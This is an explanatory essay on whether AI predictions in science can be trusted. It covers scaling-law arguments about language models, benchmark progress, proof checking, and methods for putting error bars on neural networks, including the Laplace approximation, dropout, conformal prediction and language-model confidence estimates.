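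The trial validated radiologists and software working together in one country's screening programme. It doesn't show how well the software would do alone, or in a hospital with different scanners and patients. It also measured how often the combination was right across many women, not how uncertain the result was for any one woman's scan. If "passing VVUQ" requires error bars for each prediction, Coveney and Highfield's "only if" is too strict, because it would rule out a system that finds more cancers than the existing method. The system comes close to passing if a well-measured error rate is enough, even without a mechanism.

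The philosopher Juan Manuel Durán has defended the second view, which he calls *computational reliabilism*. He and Nico Formanek set it out for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They argue that a person can be justified in believing a result if the method that produced it gives correct results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the method's inner steps. The evidence for reliability includes verification and validation, the method's past successes and failures, and the judgment of experts. Durán therefore wants much the same checks as Coveney and Highfield, but doesn't also require an explanation.

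But it is hard to say how much of a model's good record still applies after a hospital buys a new scanner or the developer updates the software. The FDA draft therefore asks companies to keep monitoring a model and to retest it if its performance changes. Durán's position also doesn't settle whether to act on a prediction, even when there is good reason to believe it. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), he and the ethicist Karin Jongsma argue that a reliable result is not enough to justify a doctor's decision, because the patient's values matter too.

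### Whether scaling can make language models reliable

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Developers measure how well it does this with a number called the *loss*, which is low if the model gave a high probability to the word that actually came next. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that the loss falls steadily as models grow:

$$L(N) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

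Here $N$ is the amount of a resource, such as parameters or training data, $A$ is a constant, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the loss falls. Coveney and Succi use $\alpha = 0.1$, which they call generous because the published values were slightly lower. Halving the loss then takes $2^{1/0.1} = 2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the resources, and cutting it to a tenth takes ten billion times. A simulation that averages random samples needs only 100 times as many samples to cut its error to a tenth, and scientists consider even that slow. Coveney and Succi conclude that no realistic amount of scaling could make language models reliable enough for science.

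They admit that loss is not the same as error. A slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm, and pushing the loss too low can make a model worse. A more basic problem with trying to halve the loss is that part of it comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, so scaling can't remove it. No model, however large, can be almost sure of the next word after "my sister's name is", as a good model can after "the capital of France is".

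*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, gives a formula for a language model's loss. It has a fixed floor plus removable parts that shrink as parameters and data increase, with an exponent of roughly 1/3. Halving the removable loss therefore takes $2^3 = 8$ times the parameters and 8 times the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so it rises about 64 times. With an exponent of 0.1, it would rise 1,024 × 1,024 times, or about a million.

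Ignoring the floor can distort the exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports fits to six language models of different sizes. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the fit much worse.

Succi, Coveney and Hansen replied to this objection, which they attribute to Liu, Liu and Gore's *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026). They say the error in a sound numerical method should shrink towards zero, so a floor is itself a sign of trouble. They also accept the exponent of 1/3 for the sake of argument and calculate the model size $N$ above which the floor exceeds the removable part of the loss. This size is about a million if the floor makes up 1% of the starting loss, and about 700 if it makes up 10%. Today's models are far larger than both, so their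 total loss falls slowly whatever the exponent of the removable part.

The calculation is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 cannot be removed. With 8 times the parameters and data, the removable part falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and the total from 2.0 to 1.85. Someone who looked only at the total would calculate an exponent of about 0.04 and call the progress hopeless, even though the model had eliminated half the removable loss. Halving the total is impossible however large the model and dataset, because 1.0 is below the floor of 1.7. That limit doesn't make the model unreliable, just as being unable to predict coin tosses doesn't make a weather forecaster unreliable.

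Succi and colleagues also cite a theory by Sharma and Kaplan that links the exponent to the number of independent directions in which the data vary, $d$. They conclude that the exponent must be below 0.1 whenever $d$ is above 40. But they present the theory's value of $4/d$ as a lower bound, so the exponent could still be above 0.1.

Their warning about cost still holds, but in a weaker form. Cutting the removable loss to a tenth would still take about a million times the computing, an increase no company can afford to repeat many times. Nobody knows exactly where the floor is. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cautions that a temporary shortage of data or a problem in training can look like a floor over a short range, and that only measurements over a long range can distinguish these from a real floor.

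### Exam scores, proofs and error bars

In January 2026 Coveney and Highfield gave the scaling argument as one reason to doubt that current AI is a step towards general intelligence. They also objected that all the leading systems derive from one design, the transformer, and don't form a proper model of the world. In a study they cite, a network learned to predict the orbits of planets but could not apply Newton's laws to new tasks. They think general intelligence will require closer attention to how the brain works, including its analogue nature.

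Since then, the systems have improved much faster than the scaling argument would suggest. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert-level questions from many fields, and the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for its latest model with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The share of wrong answers had fallen from 92% to about 26%, a factor of about 3.6. If exam errors followed the same law as the loss, with an exponent of 0.1, resources would have had to grow more than 300,000-fold in 22 months.

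The law may still hold, because much of the improvement came from training models to work through problems at length, rewarding them for correct answers, and giving them tools such as web search. Coveney and Succi had limited their calculation to plain language models, but they also thought it "highly unlikely" that reasoning models and agents built from the same parts would offer a sustainable way forward. So far these have produced large gains. This shows that a slowly falling loss is a poor guide to what such systems will be able to do, though it doesn't settle the question of general intelligence, which has no agreed definition.

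Coveney and Succi also suggested letting language models propose ideas freely and having something else check them, and this suggestion has held up better. In mathematics, a *proof checker* can do this by testing every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses AI-written proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both companies supplied versions for the proof checker Lean. Readers don't have to trust the model that wrote such a proof or know what its weights mean, but they do have to make sure the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove, much as an engineer has to make sure a program solves the right equations. A proof checker can't, however, establish that it will rain tomorrow or that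 a drug will help a particular patient.

People need error bars for predictions like these, and exam scores don't provide them. On an exam of 2,500 questions, chance alone makes a score of 74.2% uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way. That range applies to the average and doesn't help a user judge whether a particular answer is right. For that, the model's stated confidence has to match its record, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. If two models both scored 74.2%, one with 74% confidence in every answer and the other with 99%, only the first model's confidence would match its record. Phan and colleagues asked models in early 2025 how confident they were and found that they often gave wrong answers with high confidence. A higher score doesn't show that this has changed, because a model can get more questions right and still be just as overconfident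 about the ones it gets wrong.

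## Putting error bars on a neural network

Coveney's team could put error bars on CovidSim because only 19 of its inputs mattered much and each had a plausible range. A neural network may have a million weights, and nobody can give a plausible range for each one because the individual weights don't stand for anything. The curse of dimensionality is also far worse, since trying every combination of just a high and a low value for a million weights would take about $10^{301{,}030}$ runs.

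### Bayesian networks, dropout and conformal prediction

A *Bayesian neural network* has a range of possible values for each weight, some more probable than others. Its developers start with a *prior*, which describes the weights they consider plausible before seeing any data. The training data then turn the prior into a *posterior*, in which weights that fit the data are more probable. To make a prediction, the software draws many sets of weights from the posterior, runs the network with each and measures the spread of the results. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* that the exact calculation takes too much computing power for large networks, so researchers use approximations.

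*Monte Carlo dropout* is one of the methods that need the least computation. The software switches off a random selection of the network's units, makes a prediction, and repeats this with other selections. If the predicted sag of a bridge stays between 19 and 21 millimetres, the prediction is less uncertain than if it ranges from 10 to 30. A *deep ensemble* needs more computation, because developers train several networks from different random starting points and compare their predictions.

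Coveney and Highfield call dropout and Bayesian networks "ad hoc". They say these methods lack precision, break the rules of systematic uncertainty quantification and typically underestimate the true uncertainty, but they give no measurements to support this. The criticism fits dropout better than Bayesian networks in general, since Coveney's own method approximates a Bayesian network.

In *conformal prediction*, developers run the finished network on held-out examples and use its errors to set the error bars, without examining its weights. If 90% of its errors on held-out concrete samples are below 8 megapascals, a new prediction of 40 gets an interval of 32 to 48. The true values for about 90% of new samples will fall inside such intervals, provided the samples resemble the held-out ones. In this simple version every interval has the same width, so a user can't tell an easy case from a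 hard one.

### Finding the directions that matter

Edeling and Coveney start with a trained network. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small, so it ends near the bottom of a valley, where position represents the weights and height represents the loss. A *direction* is a combination of weights that change together in fixed proportions, and its *curvature* measures how sharply the loss rises along it. The valley is steep in some directions and almost flat in others.

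A full table of curvatures for a million weights would have a trillion entries. Edeling and Coveney avoid building it by using the *Lanczos algorithm*, which finds the steepest directions by repeatedly testing single directions. Each test needs one forward and one backward pass through the network per training example.

The method then gives each steep direction a variance, which says how far the weights could plausibly move along it:

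$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{\beta\lambda_j + 1/\sigma_0^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the curvature in direction $j$, $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance under the prior, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the data are weighted relative to the prior. In a flat direction, the data barely constrain the weights, so the variance stays close to $\sigma_0^2$. In a steep direction, even a small change in the weights would spoil the fit, so the variance is much smaller. Edeling and Coveney estimate $\sigma_0^2$ from the trained weights. Treating the valley as a parabola, which makes the posterior a bell curve, is called the *Laplace approximation*. David MacKay applied it to small neural networks in 1992.

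Next, the software draws perhaps 1,000 sets of weights, reruns the network with each and takes the middle 90% of the predictions as the interval. If fewer than 90% of the held-out measurements fall inside their intervals, it adds the next steepest direction and tries again. It leaves out the remaining directions because, although each matters little, there are so many that together they would often make the intervals far too wide.

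### How heavily the data should count

In standard Bayesian statistics, every data point adds evidence, so $\beta$ is the number of data points divided by the variance of the noise in the measurements. Edeling and Coveney prefer to leave out the number of data points, so that the whole dataset in effect counts as much as one measurement. They call this *mean-loss scaling* because it matches the average loss that developers normally use in training.

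Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the curvature and the prior variance are both 1, and there are 1,000 data points. Under mean-loss scaling, $\beta$ is $1/0.1^2 = 100$ and the variance is 1/101, or about 0.01. Under standard scaling, $\beta$ is 100,000 and the variance is about 0.00001.

For the squared-error loss used here, a curvature of 1 means that moving the weights by one unit typically changes the predictions by one unit. So this direction gives the predictions a standard deviation of about 0.1 under mean-loss scaling, the same as the noise, and about 0.003 under standard scaling. Under mean-loss scaling, a few directions are therefore enough to produce intervals that contain most measurements, however many data points there are.

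The narrower intervals may still be correct, because they estimate where the true curve lies, while the coverage test checks whether noisy measurements fall inside them. Statisticians usually add the noise to the interval before making that comparison, but Edeling and Coveney did not. A network that had learned the true curve perfectly, with no uncertainty in its weights, would have intervals of zero width and fail their test. The test therefore favours mean-loss scaling.

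### Curves, concrete and molecules

Edeling and Coveney first tried the method on a wavy curve with noise of 0.1, using a network with 2,701 weights. The network was small enough for them to build the full curvature table and confirm that their shortcut gave the same answers. With 50 training points, mean-loss scaling needed 2 directions to reach 90% coverage and standard scaling needed 31. With 1,000 points, the numbers were 2 and 43. The predictions under standard scaling also got worse, because the extra directions were so flat that the method took large steps along them, beyond the region where the parabola is a good approximation.

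To avoid that distortion, they also replaced the network with a straight-line approximation around its trained weights. The average predictions improved, but the intervals were too narrow. With standard scaling and 50 directions, intervals meant to cover 95% of the held-out points covered about 75% after training on 100 points and 40% after training on 1,000. Leaving out the noise could explain most of this shortfall. Intervals built from 50 directions like the one in the example would cover about 35% of the measurements even if the network had learned the curve perfectly.

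A more realistic test predicted the strength of concrete from eight features of the mixture. The network had about a million weights and was trained on 90% of 1,030 samples. Mean-loss scaling reached 90% coverage with 3 directions, while standard scaling reached only about 60% with 50 directions. Roughly 1,000 weights accounted for 95% of the sensitivity, which fits the idea that a few combinations matter most.

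However, Edeling and Coveney report coverage on the same 103 held-out samples that they used to choose the number of directions. Someone would need to check the intervals on a third set, just as a model tuned to one set of death figures needs another to validate it. Even with 103 new samples, chance alone would make a measured coverage of 90% uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way.

The last test used REINVENT, a program for designing drug molecules. Its network has about 1.6 million weights and generates each molecule as a string, one character at a time, much like a language model. To save time, Edeling and Coveney looked for the steep directions using only 2,000 of the 1.25 million training strings. When they checked this shortcut at several sample sizes, one run gave a direction that barely matched the others, probably because the Lanczos algorithm had not converged. *Optimality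 of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) warns that such methods can be numerically fragile for very large matrices, and develops an alternative that varies only a chosen subset of the weights. Edeling and Coveney suggest repeating the calculation and comparing the results.

The program produced 8,692 valid molecules in 10,000 attempts with its original weights. "Valid" means only that chemistry software could read the string and the molecule passed basic checks. Under mean-loss scaling, the number fell to 6,863 with one direction, 5,279 with two and 4,435 with three. Under standard scaling, it stayed around 8,700.

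Edeling and Coveney describe this as a test of sensitivity. They had not expected better calibration, because the program's probabilities were already reasonably accurate. They say one or two directions add meaningful variety and the third makes the program unstable. But a plausible alternative set of weights should work about as well as the trained one. With even one direction, the program failed on more than twice as many attempts, so mean-loss scaling seems to exaggerate the uncertainty here.

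### What the intervals leave out

The concrete test shows that the method can run on a network with a million weights and produce intervals of about the right width without retraining. The meaning of those intervals is less clear. In the curve test, the intervals hardly changed when the training data grew from 50 points to 1,000. That is correct for noise, which more data can't remove, but uncertainty from lack of knowledge should have shrunk. A user couldn't tell from such an interval whether collecting more data would help.

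The intervals also describe the uncertainty around only one trained network. Training again from another random start could lead to a different minimum of the loss. A deep ensemble would capture some of that variation, but Edeling and Coveney did not compare their method with ensembles, dropout or conformal prediction. The coverage may not hold for concrete that differs from the held-out samples.

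Highfield (2026) writes in *How Science Works* that his co-author's method does not make AI generally trustworthy and that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's false statements.

### Uncertainty in language models

As Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, large language models have so many weights that researchers can only approximate the posterior. Some use dropout. Others work only with LoRA weights, the small set of extra weights that developers train to adapt a finished model to a new task. *Laplace-LoRA* applies the Laplace approximation to these weights. Edeling and Coveney say it makes adapted models less overconfident, and they would like to extend their own method in the same way.

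People who use a commercial model usually can't see its weights, but they can ask it how confident it is, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's outputs, using four models and four sets of questions. No method was always best, but those that combined several signals did well under most conditions.

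Asking a model for a confidence score takes little work, but Wang and Zhang warn that the score may reflect a communication style the model learned in training. In an example from Shorinwa and colleagues, a model gave a wrong figure for the lowest temperature recorded in Antarctica and then rated its confidence at 100%.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared the two approaches on 1,500 factual questions. When they picked one right and one wrong answer at random, the model's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. When they measured confidence by how many of 16 sampled answers agreed, the figure was about 83%.

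Agreement is misleading when a model makes the same mistake every time. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a small model's sampled answers to a maths question agreed on a wrong result, although its internal state still showed signs of uncertainty. Agreement can also be inconsistent. "Where was the author of *Emma* born?" should be easier for someone who already knows that Jane Austen wrote it. But when Matta and colleagues supplied the answer to the first step of such two-step questions, the model's confidence fell in 31% of cases. Some of these falls may be chance, since 16 answers give only a rough estimate of confidence.

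Matta and colleagues also argue that calibration is not enough, because a model that states the same confidence every time can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which answers to check. Coverage has the same limitation, since intervals can contain 90% of the measurements without being wider where the network makes larger errors. Edeling and Coveney report the coverage of their intervals but don't measure whether larger errors come with wider intervals.

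### Building physical laws into the model

Coveney and Highfield's other remedy, "Big AI", builds in known physical laws so that the network has less to learn. For the bridge, an engineer could keep the beam formula and train a network only on the difference between the formula and the gauge. If the formula gives 20 millimetres and the gauge reads 26, the network has to account for only the remaining 6. The formula still uses the stiffness of the steel, which the engineer can measure, and it still gives a sensible starting point for an unfamiliar bridge. Developers can also design a network so that it cannot violate a law such as the conservation of energy.

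Coveney and Highfield want such laws to restrict the possible values of the parameters and, ideally, every parameter to correspond to something physical. They point out that some recent AI models for predicting how proteins bind to other molecules produce results that violate physics and chemistry. As a better example, they cite NowcastNet, which combines the equations of fluid flow with deep learning to forecast rain a short time ahead and has reportedly done better than traditional numerical models. That is evidence that adding machine learning to physics helps, but showing that the physics helps would require a comparison with machine learning alone.

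To support this, they cite research in fluid dynamics, where networks with built-in physics often do better than networks trained on data alone. They also rate uncertainty quantification as "weak" in pure AI and "strong" in physics-informed AI, but don't measure either. Their plan for the next one to three years includes benchmarks to compare the two approaches across several fields, so they recognise that more evidence is needed.

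Big AI would still need methods like Edeling and Coveney's, because the network that corrects the beam formula has weights without physical meaning and its predictions need error bars. But if the correction is only a few millimetres, even a large percentage error in it may not matter much.

Coveney and Highfield acknowledge that physics-informed models need well-understood equations and may perform poorly in fields such as economics, where the laws are unknown or poorly defined. Big AI will therefore probably help most in the sciences where they already trusted computer predictions most. It helps much less with a chatbot's answer to a history question, because no known equation determines whether the answer is true.
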